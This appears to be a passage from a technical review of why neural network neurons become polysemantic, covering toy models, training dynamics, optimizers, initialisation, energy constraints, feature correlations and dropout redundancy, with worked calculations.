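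Noise that is independently +σ or −σ on each neuron, with equal chances, has an excess kurtosis of −2. A feature on one neuron always receives noise of ±σ. A feature spread evenly over four neurons, with a weight of 1/2 on each, receives ±2σ an eighth of the time, ±σ half the time and zero otherwise. The noise has a variance of σ² in both cases, but it can reach 2σ only for the spread-out feature.

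The larger values matter because of the ReLU on the output. Suppose the feature is absent and its estimate without noise is −σ/2. The noise then causes an error only when it lifts the estimate above zero. The average squared error is 0.125σ² if the feature is on one neuron and 0.203σ² if it is on four. With an estimate of −σ, the errors are 0 and 0.063σ². Concentrating the feature therefore reduces the error in both cases. But if the estimate without noise is exactly zero, both errors are σ²/2 and concentrating the feature has no advantage. Noise of this kind favors sparse weights only when the estimates of absent features are somewhat below zero, which requires feature directions more than 90 degrees apart or a negative constant at the output.

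Once features concentrate on single neurons, the earlier argument about collisions applies. Chance determines which neuron each feature is most likely to settle on, and two features of opposite sign can share the same neuron.

A hidden layer with its own activation function gives noise another way to produce sparsity. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023) reports that training networks to handle random noise has the same effect as adding three terms to the loss. These terms favor neurons that fire rarely, have inputs well away from the point where the ReLU switches them on, and have specialized weights. A neuron whose input is far below zero passes on no noise, because a small disturbance leaves the ReLU's output at zero. The ReLU already makes the neuron axes special here, so the noise doesn't have to. When the networks learned to reconstruct noisy photographs from CIFAR-10,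 a standard collection of small images, their neurons came to resemble those in biological visual systems.

This makes the mechanism more plausible in networks trained without an L1 penalty. But sparse firing is only one part of the mechanism, and a neuron that fires rarely may still fire for two unrelated things. Noise can also have the opposite effect on weights, favoring redundant copies of a feature on several neurons.

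### What if the features occur together?

The 2023 model's training data never has two features in the same input. A reader who commented on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on this. If two features share a neuron with opposite signs and both are present, their activations cancel and the network outputs zero for both. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero with enough training, if each feature appeared independently and not too rarely.

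Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that it is still fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together. Dogs and airplanes, for example, seldom appear in the same photograph. The researchers expected the competition between neurons to dominate most of the time. They also agreed that the effect would be good to measure, and the reader wished the model had a setting for how often features coincide.

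A calculation with two features, which is not part of the exchange, suggests that a collision can persist once it has formed, even when the features occur together. Let features i and j have weights of 1 and −1 on neuron 1, let feature j be present in a fraction p of inputs, and let both be present in a fraction q. When both are present, the squared error is 2. Feature j could move to an unused neuron by gradually gaining a weight of ε there while its weight on neuron 1 changes from −1 to −√(1 − ε²), which keeps the length of its weight vector at 1.

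When both features are present, this move raises each estimate from 0 to about ε²/2, which reduces the squared error by about 2ε². But it also increases the L1 penalty by about λε in every input that contains feature j. The average change in the loss is therefore about

λpε − 2qε²

For small ε, the added loss is larger than the reduction, because ε² is much smaller than ε. The loss rises until ε reaches λp/4q and returns to its starting value only at about λp/2q. If the features are independent and equally common, q equals p². With λ = 0.01 and p = 0.05, the loss rises until the new weight is 0.05 and falls below its starting value only once the weight exceeds 0.1. With p = 0.01, the weight has to reach about 0.4. Gradient descent takes small steps that lower the loss, so it stays where it is.

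Separating the features completely would still be better. When both are present, this would remove an error of 2 and add only 2λ to the penalty, since the activations would no longer cancel. The network is stuck in a local optimum, a solution that is better than all nearby ones but not the best overall. But if the features never occur together, the mixed solution is exactly as good as the separated one.

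The calculation doesn't fully answer the objection, because it starts from a complete collision. Earlier in training, each feature still has small weights on many other neurons. If the features are common enough, errors on inputs that contain both could push their directions apart before the penalty removes those weights. How often this happens probably depends on how the rate at which the features occur together compares with λ. The prediction that mixing would disappear is therefore plausible for common features, but the reply by Lecomte and colleagues is more convincing for rare ones.

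Features that occur together by chance can also share a neuron, at least in sparse autoencoders. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that an autoencoder's neurons become polysemantic when two features are often present in the same input, even if they coincide no more often than chance would predict. The features mix because the autoencoder has to reconstruct the input accurately while using as little activity as possible.

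The two results are compatible because the neurons combine features in different ways. In a benign collision, the features have opposite signs and cancel when both are present, so it is harmful for them to appear together. A neuron in a sparse autoencoder can instead represent two features at once, and this reduces activity more when they often appear together. Features appearing together more often could therefore reduce the first kind of mixing and increase the second.

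### How far the model is from real networks

Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that L1 penalties are uncommon in practice and are not the main reason modern networks have privileged bases. They suggest looking for similar competition between neurons in layers with nonlinear activation functions or layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard range. Without such evidence, the toy model shows that chance can produce polysemantic neurons but gives little indication of how often this happens in a language model or an image classifier.

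A more serious difference is that the toy model's hidden layer has no ReLU. A ReLU there would erase the negative activations that represent one of the two features on a shared neuron. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but in the toy model, two features that drive a neuron in the same direction form a malign collision, which training breaks up.

For neurons like this one, the features must be told apart in another way, and Lecomte and colleagues propose that the network uses context. If two features never occur in the same context, other neurons can indicate which context applies, and later layers can use this to interpret the shared neuron. For example, an image classifier could combine neuron 4e:55 with neurons that detect fur or wheels. Collisions of the same sign would then be harmless too, and the estimate of n²/4m would need revising, because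 it assumes that a collision survives only if the signs are opposite.

Some other simplifications probably matter less. The model uses the same weights for writing and reading features, but Lecomte and colleagues argue that separate sets of weights would reinforce each other during training and end up nearly identical, provided they start small or shrink slightly at every step. The theory also lacks a proof that the neuron with the strongest initial tie to a feature stays ahead throughout training. Lecomte and colleagues could analyse feature benefit and regularization rigorously only by leaving out interference. But the estimate needs only that the winning neurons are spread evenly over the layer and are independent from one feature to the next, which the experiments suggest is roughly true.

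The features in the model are also equally important and never outnumber the neurons. Language models probably have far more features than neurons, in which case some mixing is unavoidable, but chance could still add to it. Suppose a layer has 250 neurons and 300 features, and each neuron can hold one positive and one negative feature. At least 50 neurons must then be shared. If the features were placed at random, about 90 would be shared, 40 more than necessary. This example extends the model beyond the conditions Lecomte and colleagues tested, and interference would be stronger in such a layer.

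Avoidable mixing might also be easier to remove. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that changes to training, such as duplicating a mixed neuron and retraining the copies, could eliminate it without a new architecture, since it depends on the starting weights and the path of training. In their workshop paper, they call for research on how much performance a network would lose by becoming less polysemantic. In the toy model with one feature per input, it would lose none, because the clean and mixed solutions have the same loss.

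## Training that settles on mixed neurons when clean ones would do as well

A network can often solve its task equally well in several ways, some with clean neurons and others with mixed ones. Chance collisions are one way it can end up with mixed ones. More generally, the solution it reaches depends on the path training takes, and so on the learning rate, the optimizer and the starting weights.

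### Equal loss with different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found clean and mixed solutions to the same task in a small network. Their data have 512 features. Each is present in one of every 64 inputs, so an average input contains eight. A feature that is present takes a random value between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 values into 64 numbers, and the network must recover the original values from them. The network has a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, each with a ReLU and an adjustable constant called a bias, followed by a linear output. The loss is the squared error.

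To find out how mixed a neuron is, they present each feature alone, with value 1, and calculate

r = (largest activation for any one feature) / (sum of the positive activations for all features)

A neuron that responds to only one feature has a score, r, of 1. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic if r is above 0.999, a threshold it calls arbitrary. The threshold is strict, since a neuron with an activation of 1 for one feature and 0.01 for another scores 0.990 and fails.

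They then trained copies of the network with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The final losses were almost identical (if anything, slightly lower at high learning rates), but low learning rates produced many polysemantic neurons, while high ones produced mostly clean neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons with scores between 0.9 and 0.999.

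Most of the polysemantic neurons in these networks fire for most of the 512 features, unlike the collisions Lecomte and colleagues describe, in which two features share a neuron. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how the most mixed networks solve the task, even though they had chosen the features themselves.

They suspect that the clean and mixed solutions are separate minima, with no path of equal loss between them. With such a path, training would probably drift along it after the loss levelled off, and the number of monosemantic neurons would keep changing. In the basic experiment, that number mostly settled. It kept rising when some features were much rarer than others, but they attribute this to the network still learning the rare features. They hold the view weakly, and this evidence for it is indirect.

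### What the compressed input changes

The hidden layer has twice as many neurons as features, so a lack of neurons cannot explain the mixing. But the model still has superposition, because its input represents 512 features in 64 dimensions. Before the ReLU, the activations of all 1,024 neurons are linear functions of those 64 numbers plus a constant, so the feature directions must overlap there too. The network has to use the ReLU to separate them.

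Interference between features explains why the clean neurons have moderately negative biases. Suppose each feature has a direction of length 1 in the input. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically have inner products of about 1/8, so eight features with random values shift the reading of an absent feature by about 0.2. (This estimate is not in the paper.) As in the basic toy model, a negative bias lets the ReLU remove these small false readings. In one network that Jermyn and colleagues examined closely, the clean neurons contributed to the output only once a feature's value reached about 0.4. When features were four times rarer, and interference therefore weaker, this threshold was about 0.3. The polysemantic neurons had small positive biases.

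Compression also reverses an effect from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where common features produced clean neurons. With compression, neurons became more mixed once an average input contained more than about 16 features, and at 128 almost none were monosemantic. At 128, an average input has twice as many features as numbers, so exact recovery is impossible.

### Steering training with a negative bias

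Since clean neurons end up with negative biases, Jermyn and colleagues tried starting all biases near −1. The inputs to the ReLU are at first only about 1/8 in size, too small to overcome such a bias, so no neuron fires and the network cannot learn. They therefore added a small amount of weight decay to the biases only. This moves the biases slightly towards zero at every step until some neurons begin to fire and ordinary learning takes over. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would be a minimum of the original loss.

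With this start, the network found highly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate they tried, with similar or slightly lower loss. The exact starting bias mattered little as long as it was below about −1/8, the scale of the inputs to the ReLU. With biases closer to zero than that, the number of monosemantic neurons fell rapidly. A plausible reason, which they did not test, is that at first a neuron with a very negative bias fires only on the few inputs that best match its weights and so learns from only a few features.

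An L1 penalty on the activations can also produce clean neurons, but it changes the loss function. The starting bias changes only where training begins, and it gave about as many monosemantic neurons as the best network with an L1 penalty, with a loss at least as good. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the path of training matters.

The results were different when the network had to output absolute values. In this task, each feature value is the difference between two sparse values and can be negative. The hidden layer had 2,048 neurons, four per feature, although two per feature are enough to compute an absolute value. Networks with more monosemantic neurons had lower losses, so the mixed solutions were worse ones in which training had become stuck.

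Even with a starting bias of −1, some networks now became largely polysemantic unless the learning rate was high or the weight decay was slow. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that this task takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases pass through the useful range before the network has learned its features. Very rare features caused a similar problem in the original task. Each one appeared so seldom that the biases had mostly decayed before the network learned it, and slower decay produced more monosemantic neurons. Rare features can therefore lead to mixed neurons because they take longer to learn, as well as through the trade-off that Elhage and colleagues described.

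### How much the number of neurons matters

Jermyn and colleagues also compared a negative starting bias with an ordinary start near zero at different hidden layer widths. The negative bias generally produced more monosemantic neurons. Its effect on the loss depended on whether the layer had a neuron for every feature.

| Neurons (for 512 features) | Loss with a negative starting bias, compared with an ordinary start |
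|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Between 256 and 512 neurons, networks with cleaner neurons perform slightly worse, as the capacity explanation would predict. Above 512, they perform better, yet ordinary training still produces many mixed neurons. The same type of network can therefore have mixed neurons for lack of space at one width and because of its training at another. Jermyn and colleagues emphasize lack of space more, and tentatively describe polysemanticity as the way a model compensates for having too few neurons.

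Widening the network increased the number of monosemantic neurons but not always their share, which was highest at one neuron per feature. The researchers suspect that the widest networks would have become more monosemantic with longer training. Extra neurons also require more computation. When the researchers tried to reduce it by removing connections at random, the loss rose so much that an ordinary network using the same amount of computation did better.

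### The neurons that stay mixed

Even the cleanest networks kept a small group of polysemantic neurons. There were 33 with 32 input numbers, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. The size of the group therefore depends on the size of the input, not on the number of features.

Together, the mixed neurons perform an almost linear operation. A clean neuron outputs zero for weak signals, but a weak signal may come from a feature that is present at a low value, so the best estimate is slightly above zero. The mixed neurons correct for this by adding between 0.09 and 0.16 times a feature's value to its output, a similar fraction for every feature.

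Jermyn and colleagues found that the linear map from true to estimated feature values through these neurons is close to the identity on some dimensions and zero on the rest. At most 64 dimensions can be preserved, because everything passes through 64 numbers. If the map is a projection onto 64 of the 512 dimensions, it returns on average 64/512 = 0.125 of each feature's value, near the middle of the observed range. Such a projection also needs only about 64 neurons, which explains the size of the group, but nobody has explained why the group always has at least one more than 64.

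The small positive biases keep these neurons mostly in the range where the ReLU leaves its input unchanged, as the added constant did in the rotated example with Korean text and car fronts. Within that range, many different sets of weights give the same linear map, so there is no reason for any one neuron to represent a single feature.

### Optimizers that treat each coordinate separately

In a layer with no element-wise operation, the optimizer determines whether individual coordinates have any special status. In a network with two weight matrices and no activation function, rotating the hidden layer and adjusting the next weights to match leaves the output the same, as in the earlier example of word embeddings. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, write out the equations for training such a network by gradient descent. The rotation cancels out of these equations,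 so learning proceeds identically for every rotation. If the starting weights favour no direction, the hidden coordinates end up as arbitrary mixtures of features, and a coordinate would represent only one feature by chance.

Transformers have a similar symmetry in the residual stream. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that if two transformers differ only by such a rotation and train on the same data in the same order, plain gradient descent gives them the same outputs at every step. Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, does not, because it divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients have been.

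For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient is (1, 0.1). Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, almost entirely along the first axis. Adam's first step has the same size η for each parameter, so it moves by (−η, −η), at 45 degrees to both axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.78, −0.64) and Adam moves by (−η, η), which is about (−1.41η, 0) in the original axes. Adam's two steps have the same length but point in directions 45 degrees apart, although only the description of the problem has changed.

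In real transformers, single coordinates of the residual stream are special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attributed the effect to the Adam optimizer. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, supports part of this account by showing that Adam makes two rotationally equivalent transformers diverge from the first training step. Muon, a newer optimizer, passes Singh's mathematical test for respecting rotations, so it should give single coordinates no special status in such layers.

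Adam may also work better with the original parameter axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space.

Diego Caples argues in an online comment that gradient descent can produce features that line up with coordinates but is very unlikely to. Adam can align features with coordinates, but a coordinate that is special in some way, such as taking unusually large values, can still respond to many features. In a hidden layer with a ReLU, the neuron axes are special whichever optimizer is used. Jermyn and colleagues trained all their networks with LAMB, a relative of Adam for large batches, so their experiments don't show whether plain gradient descent would reach the same mixture of solutions.

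### Large starting weights

The size of the starting weights determines how much neurons' weights have to change during training. Suppose a signal passes through two weights, both equal to 10, and their product has to grow by 1. Increasing each weight by 0.05, or half a percent, is enough. If both weights start at 0.1, each has to grow about tenfold.

A network with large starting weights can therefore learn its task through many tiny adjustments. Its neurons keep roughly the responses they had before training, which are random mixtures of input features. Researchers call this the lazy regime and contrast it with the feature-learning regime, in which small starting weights force neurons to develop new responses. Neurons in a lazy network stay mixed because the network can learn its task without changing them much, largely regardless of how many features there are.

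Lazy training is probably not the main cause of mixed neurons in successful models. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues note that lazy networks tend to perform worse on new data. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that theorems about this regime may explain why very wide networks reach a low loss, but not how they learn features. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 each have their own orientation, so they are very unlikely to be random responses left over from the start of training. But some neurons can keep part of their initial mixture even in a network that isn't entirely lazy.

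### Shared neurons that learn faster

Neurons can also become mixed while they are learning features, because a neuron with several uses may learn faster. This is the main argument of *Make Haste Slowly*, in which Jarvis and colleagues train a network to describe items in different contexts. The input specifies one item, such as a canary, and one of three contexts, which might be questions about how it looks, moves and lives. The network must output one block of properties in every context, and each of three further blocks in only one. It has a single hidden layer with ReLUs, small starting weights, ample neurons and no penalty on its activations.

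The trained network had no neurons reserved for a single context, although reserving some for each would be an obvious solution. One group of neurons was active in all three contexts, and three other groups were each active in two.

To explain this, they treat each ReLU as a switch that is either on or off. Neurons that are on for the same inputs then behave like a small linear network. In this task, the pattern of switches stays the same throughout training. If we look at one group alone and assume that its two layers have equally strong weights, their equations reduce to

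τ db/dt = 2b(s − bd)

where b is how strongly the group has learned a particular relation between input and output, s is the strength of that relation in the data, d is the variance of the input and τ sets the time scale. While b is small, it grows in proportion to e^(2st/τ), so doubling s halves the time the group needs.

The value of s is an average over the whole dataset, and inputs for which the group is off contribute nothing to it. Suppose an item has a property that the network must output in all three contexts. A group active in every context then has an s three times as large as a group active in one, and learns the property in about a third of the time. Once it has, little error remains for slower groups to learn from. Jarvis and colleagues call this competition a neural race.

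They proved that removing an input or output from a group can never increase its largest s, which helped them rule out most other arrangements. To choose between the remaining two, they simulated one with each context group active in a single context and one with each active in two. The groups active in two contexts learned faster, and their loss matched the ReLU network's throughout training.

The resulting neurons depend on one another. A group active in two contexts also produces properties that belong to the wrong context, and other groups have to cancel them. The responses of a single neuron therefore make sense only in combination with those of the rest.

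The sharing increased with the number of contexts. With three, four and five contexts, each context group was active in all contexts but one. When the researchers added a second hidden layer, the first layer's neurons became active for every input. The second layer again had one common group and other groups that were each active in two of the three contexts.

In a simpler experiment in the same paper, the network had to classify a few points that a straight boundary could separate by a gap of 2Δ. Whenever Δ was below about 0.82, the network learned a more complicated boundary instead, because the neurons for that solution learned faster.

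This account is more convincing for features that are useful in similar ways than for arbitrary combinations, such as citations and Korean text. The contexts in the main task share their items and many properties, and the advantage of sharing neurons comes from this common structure. Unrelated features presumably have much less of it. It is also debatable whether the neurons in the task are polysemantic, because a neuron that is active in every context except one could count as a clean detector for the absence of that context.

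### Neurons with a head start

Differences in learning speed can also make neurons cleaner. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear network with two hidden neurons that learns a single relation between input and output. Either neuron could represent the relation alone, or the two could share it.

Each neuron has a vector of input weights w and one output weight h. The imbalance between them,

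λ = h² − |w|²

stays constant during training by gradient descent with small steps. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, a neuron's learning speed depends on

k = √(4s² + λ²)

where s is again the strength of the relation to be learned. For s = 1, a balanced neuron has k = 2 and a neuron with λ = 3 has k = 3.6. As the faster neuron learns, it reduces the error that remains, which slows the other down further. If the gap is large enough, the first neuron finishes before the second has properly started, and a single neuron carries the whole relation. With similar imbalances, both neurons learn part of it.

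They found the same sensitivity in nonlinear networks. They trained a network with two hidden neurons to imitate one with a single hidden neuron, and whether one neuron took over depended most on how unequal the two output weights were at the start. This held for both ReLU and sigmoidal activation functions, although earlier work had suggested that the activation function was decisive.

These experiments test whether one feature is spread over several neurons. This differs from polysemanticity, where one neuron represents several features, but a layer that spreads each of its features over many neurons will usually have mixed neurons.

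A test with several features is more relevant to polysemanticity. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a set of coordinates and reconstructs the image from them, on computer-generated pictures of simple objects. They multiplied the starting weights of the encoder's earlier layers by a gain g and those of its last layer by 1/g. With smaller gains, the coordinates separated the properties of the pictures better. The researchers gave examples of a coordinate that controlled one property at a gain of 0.3 and one that mixed several at a gain of 2.

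The reconstruction error was very similar across gains, so the starting weights seem to have determined which of the comparably good solutions training reached. However, the training loss also included a penalty that encourages separate coordinates, so the total loss may still have differed. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues describe the result as preliminary.

### Why training may never separate rare features

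Sparse features make it easier for training to stop at a mixed solution. Lawrence Chan argues in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* that even if the best solution has one feature per neuron, the training pressure toward it may be tiny. A mixed neuron often causes errors only when two of its features are present together. If each is independently present in 1% of inputs, exactly one is present in 1.98% of inputs and both in 0.01%, a ratio of about 200 to one. At 0.1%, the ratio is about 2,000 to one. Random variation in the gradients or a weight penalty can easily outweigh such weak pressure.

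Chan checked this on small networks that computed absolute values or detected pairs of features, with enough neurons for a clean, error-free solution. The networks often got stuck in mixed solutions with a small remaining loss. Much wider networks reached zero loss, but their neurons were still polysemantic. Chan mentions these experiments only in a footnote, without figures, so they are weaker evidence than the work of Jermyn and colleagues. He still considers imperfect training one of the most likely alternatives to superposition in real networks.

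The main objection is that large models may have no clean solution. Bricken and colleagues, including Jermyn, spent considerable time trying to build language models with clean neurons and concluded that the approach was not viable. They accept that clean and mixed solutions can have the same loss under squared error. But language models train on cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct next token, and mixing can itself be an advantage under that loss. A layer also needs at least as many neurons as features to give each feature a clean neuron, and the layers of a language model probably have far fewer neurons than features.

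This objection is a strong reason to doubt that a different starting bias would make a language model fully monosemantic, but a weaker reason to doubt that training influences how mixed the neurons are. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, a negative starting bias made a large share of neurons monosemantic even when there were fewer neurons than features, with little or no increase in loss.

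## When mixing features pays although there are neurons to spare

Some objectives favor mixed neurons even if the layer has a neuron for every feature. Different starting weights or a better optimizer would not then give each feature its own neuron, because the mixed solution satisfies the objective better. Researchers have traced this advantage to penalties on activity, correlations between features, noise, the computation a layer performs and the loss function.

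### Activity that costs energy

A brain cell cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that when features vary independently, these two constraints favor neurons that each respond to at most one feature. In their simplest model, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant offset, and it can never be negative. The total variance of the neurons is fixed, so the network can't save energy by silencing all of them. Under these conditions, average squared activity is lowest when no neuron mixes features.

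Mixing independent features can require a larger offset to keep a neuron's activity from going negative. Suppose two independent features have the same variance and range from −1 to 1, and a neuron combines them as 0.8f₁ − 0.6f₂. This sum can fall to −1.4, so the neuron needs an offset of 1.4. A neuron that carries only f₁, with a weight of 1, has the same variance but needs an offset of only 1.

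Whittington and colleagues also trained linear networks on six independent features. The neurons separated the features only when all the constraints were in place. Penalties that encourage sparse activity did not separate the features, so the researchers concluded that a ReLU helps by preventing negative activity, not by making activity sparse.

### Missing combinations of features

Features don't have to be independent for clean neurons to be best. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived the exact condition for a layer with more neurons than features. The network minimizes

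⟨Σₖ zₖ²⟩ + λ(|W_in|² + |W_out|²)

where zₖ is the activity of neuron k, the angle brackets stand for the average over the data, and |W_in|² and |W_out|² are the sums of the squared weights into and out of the layer. Activity is again linear in the features and never negative, and a linear read-out must recover every feature exactly.

Consider a neuron with weights a₁ to aₙ, and measure each feature from its average. The neuron's average squared activity is the variance of Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ plus the square of the offset, which has to cancel the lowest value the sum ever takes. If we split the neuron into clean ones with the same weights, each needs an offset only for its own feature. The best solution has only clean neurons if splitting saves activity for every set of weights that mixes features, which means

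(min Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢaⱼ⟨fᵢfⱼ⟩ > Σⱼ (aⱼ min fⱼ)²

Each minimum is taken over the data, and the sign of each feature is chosen so that it extends at least as far above its average as below. The strength of the weight penalty, λ, does not appear, so it does not affect whether mixing is beneficial.

For two uncorrelated features that range from −1 to 1, with both weights equal to 1, the right-hand side is 2. If both features are sometimes −1 together, their sum can fall to −2, so the left-hand side is 4 and clean neurons are more efficient. But if that corner of the joint range is missing and the sum never falls below −1, the left-hand side is 1 and the shared neuron is more efficient. The two sides are equal when the lowest sum is −√2, about −1.41, so a small missing corner doesn't change which option is more efficient.

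Dorrell and colleagues also give a geometric version of the test. The smallest convex region containing all the data points must enclose an ellipse, whose shape depends on the features' minimum values and correlations. In this example the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. A full square of combinations encloses the circle, and still does if we cut off a corner, as long as the cut doesn't go past the edge of the circle.

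A complete code for two features shows the saving. The table lists four equally common inputs, in which the two features are never both far from zero. The clean neurons compute f₁ + 1 and f₂ + 1, and the mixed neurons compute (f₁ + f₂ + 1)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂ + 1)/√2.

| Input (f₁, f₂) | Activity of the clean neurons | Activity of the mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 and 1 | 1.41 and 1.41 |
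| (−1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 2 | 1.41 and 0 |
| (0, −1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Average total of squared activity | 3 | 2 |

Both codes allow exact recovery with weights of the same total size, but the mixed code uses a third less activity. If the four inputs were instead the corners of the square, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), the clean code would have an activity of 4 and the mixed code 6.

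### Tests of the range condition

In the linear model, Dorrell and colleagues could switch the best solution from clean to mixed by removing a single data point. They then looked for the same pattern in nonlinear networks. In one task, the network receives an image with one lit pixel and reports the pixel's region and its position within that region, each as a number from 1 to 9. With a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden neurons separated the two numbers when the numbers were independent. Removing more combinations from the corners of the 9-by-9 grid of possible pairs made the neurons more mixed, but removing the diagonal did not. Correlating the numbers while keeping the corners also caused less mixing than removing the corners.

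The condition may also explain a puzzle about mixed-selective neurons, the neuroscience term for neurons that respond to combinations of variables. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around, encoded only position in one experiment with rewards but shifted towards the rewards in another. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments, but every combination of the two was possible only in the first. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track both variables. Each neuron encoded a single variable as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, but neurons became mixed when the rewards were in fixed places in every room.

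Later work makes it less likely that such mixing is only a failure of optimization. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) show in *Convex Efficient Coding* that a large family of these coding problems, including some that correspond to nonlinear networks, is convex, so every local optimum is also global.

The theory is harder to apply to language models. In the linear model, mixing features is advantageous only because of the activity penalty, which ordinary training rarely includes. Dorrell and colleagues point to ReLUs and weight decay as common counterparts of their constraints, but weight decay penalizes weights, not activity. Their theory also requires perfect recovery of the features, so one rare data point can determine the outcome. When the researchers allowed some error, the network ignored very rare points.

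The energy argument also gives little reason to mix rare features that are either on or off. This calculation is not in the paper. Suppose two features are each present, with value 1, in a fraction p of inputs, and both are present in a fraction q. A neuron that computes f₁ + f₂ has an average squared activity of 2p + 2q, while two clean neurons have a total of 2p. The shared neuron therefore never uses less energy than the two clean ones, and it uses the same amount only if the features never occur together.

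Mixing does help with rare features if one implies the other. Let feature A be "dog" and feature B be "dog with floppy ears", so B never occurs without A. If each feature has its own neuron, both neurons fire for a floppy-eared dog. If the first neuron instead computes A − B, it fires only for dogs without floppy ears, so the network has less activity whenever B is present. But these features are closely related, so few people would call the neuron puzzlingly polysemantic.

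### Correlated features

Chan suggests in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* that a network may use one neuron for a weighted combination of two strongly correlated features. If both features have variance 1 and correlation ρ, a neuron that carries only the first leaves a mean squared error of 1 − ρ² in the best linear estimate of the second. If the neuron carries their sum instead, the total error for both features is 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.9, carrying the sum reduces the total error from 0.19 to 0.10.

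With a second neuron, the network can represent both features exactly, either with one neuron for each feature or with one for their sum and one for their difference. Correlation alone then gives mixing no advantage. But the second neuron reduces the error by only 0.10, and a penalty on weights can outweigh that reduction. The network may then keep one shared neuron even though others are free.

Experiments by Prieto and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained autoencoders on 12 features with circular correlations, like those between months of the year. With few dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle, but with 12 dimensions each feature had its own perpendicular direction. In a larger model of 10,000 words, related words formed clusters when the layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

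Weight decay has this effect because shared directions need smaller weights. If each of n features has a direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to about n. If the model instead projects the features onto their m strongest shared directions, the total is only m. However, the hidden layers in these experiments have no activation function, so the results are about feature directions, not neurons. The larger model also had far fewer dimensions than words at every size tested, so its results don't show what happens when there are neurons to spare.

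Chan himself points out the main weakness of this explanation, which is that in the clearest cases in language models, the features that share a neuron are almost certainly unrelated. He also notes that datasets contain correlations people don't easily notice, such as traces of a particular camera or of image processing, so some features that look unrelated may be correlated.

Hidden correlations are unlikely to rescue the explanation for a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests. If two features are each present in 1% of inputs and never occur together, their correlation is only about −0.01. A neuron gains almost nothing from a correlation this small. (Sparse autoencoders can merge features that coincide only by chance, but their training has a different objective.)

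### Redundancy against dropout

A network may also mix features to protect them from noise. Some noise concentrates each feature on one neuron, as we saw earlier, but dropout encourages the network to spread each feature over several. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's neurons to zero at each training step, so a feature that depends on one neuron disappears whenever dropout removes that neuron.

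Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat the layers of a network as a noisy channel. Let C be the amount of information a layer can carry without dropout, and D the share of neurons that dropout removes. If the code has no redundancy, each layer loses a fraction D of what reaches it, and after N layers

C(1 − D)ᴺ

is left. A code that can correct errors restores the lost information at each layer, so that the network can carry about C(1 − D) through all of them. With D = 0.2 and ten layers, about 11% of the original capacity remains without error correction and 80% with it.

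This explains why a network would want redundancy, but not why it would mix features, since with enough neurons it could keep several clean copies of each feature. Mixing has an advantage that a small example, not from the paper, can show. Suppose four neurons store two features, A and B. A clean code stores each feature twice, while a mixed code stores A, B, A + B and A − B. Any two neurons of the mixed code are enough to recover both features, but the clean code fails if both copies of one feature are lost. With D = 0.2, both features can be recovered in 97% of cases with the mixed code and in 92% with the clean one.

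The mixed code works better only if later layers can detect which neurons are missing. If they can only take a fixed weighted sum of the four activations, and A and B are uncorrelated and equally strong, both codes have the same minimum average squared error. Marshall and Kirchner's proof uses a code in which no working neuron is ever at zero, so a zero always marks a missing neuron. In a ReLU layer with rare features, most activations are zero anyway, so later layers can't easily distinguish a missing neuron from an inactive one.

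Their measurements show redundancy more clearly than mixing. They calculated the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which give the variance along successive perpendicular directions. If the eigenvalues fall steeply, a few directions carry most of the variance, which they take as a sign of redundancy. In an image autoencoder, more dropout generally made the eigenvalues fall faster. In the language model GPT-2 XL, the eigenvalues fell slowly in every layer. But rotating a layer's activations changes what every neuron responds to without changing the eigenvalues, so this test cannot show whether the neurons mix features.

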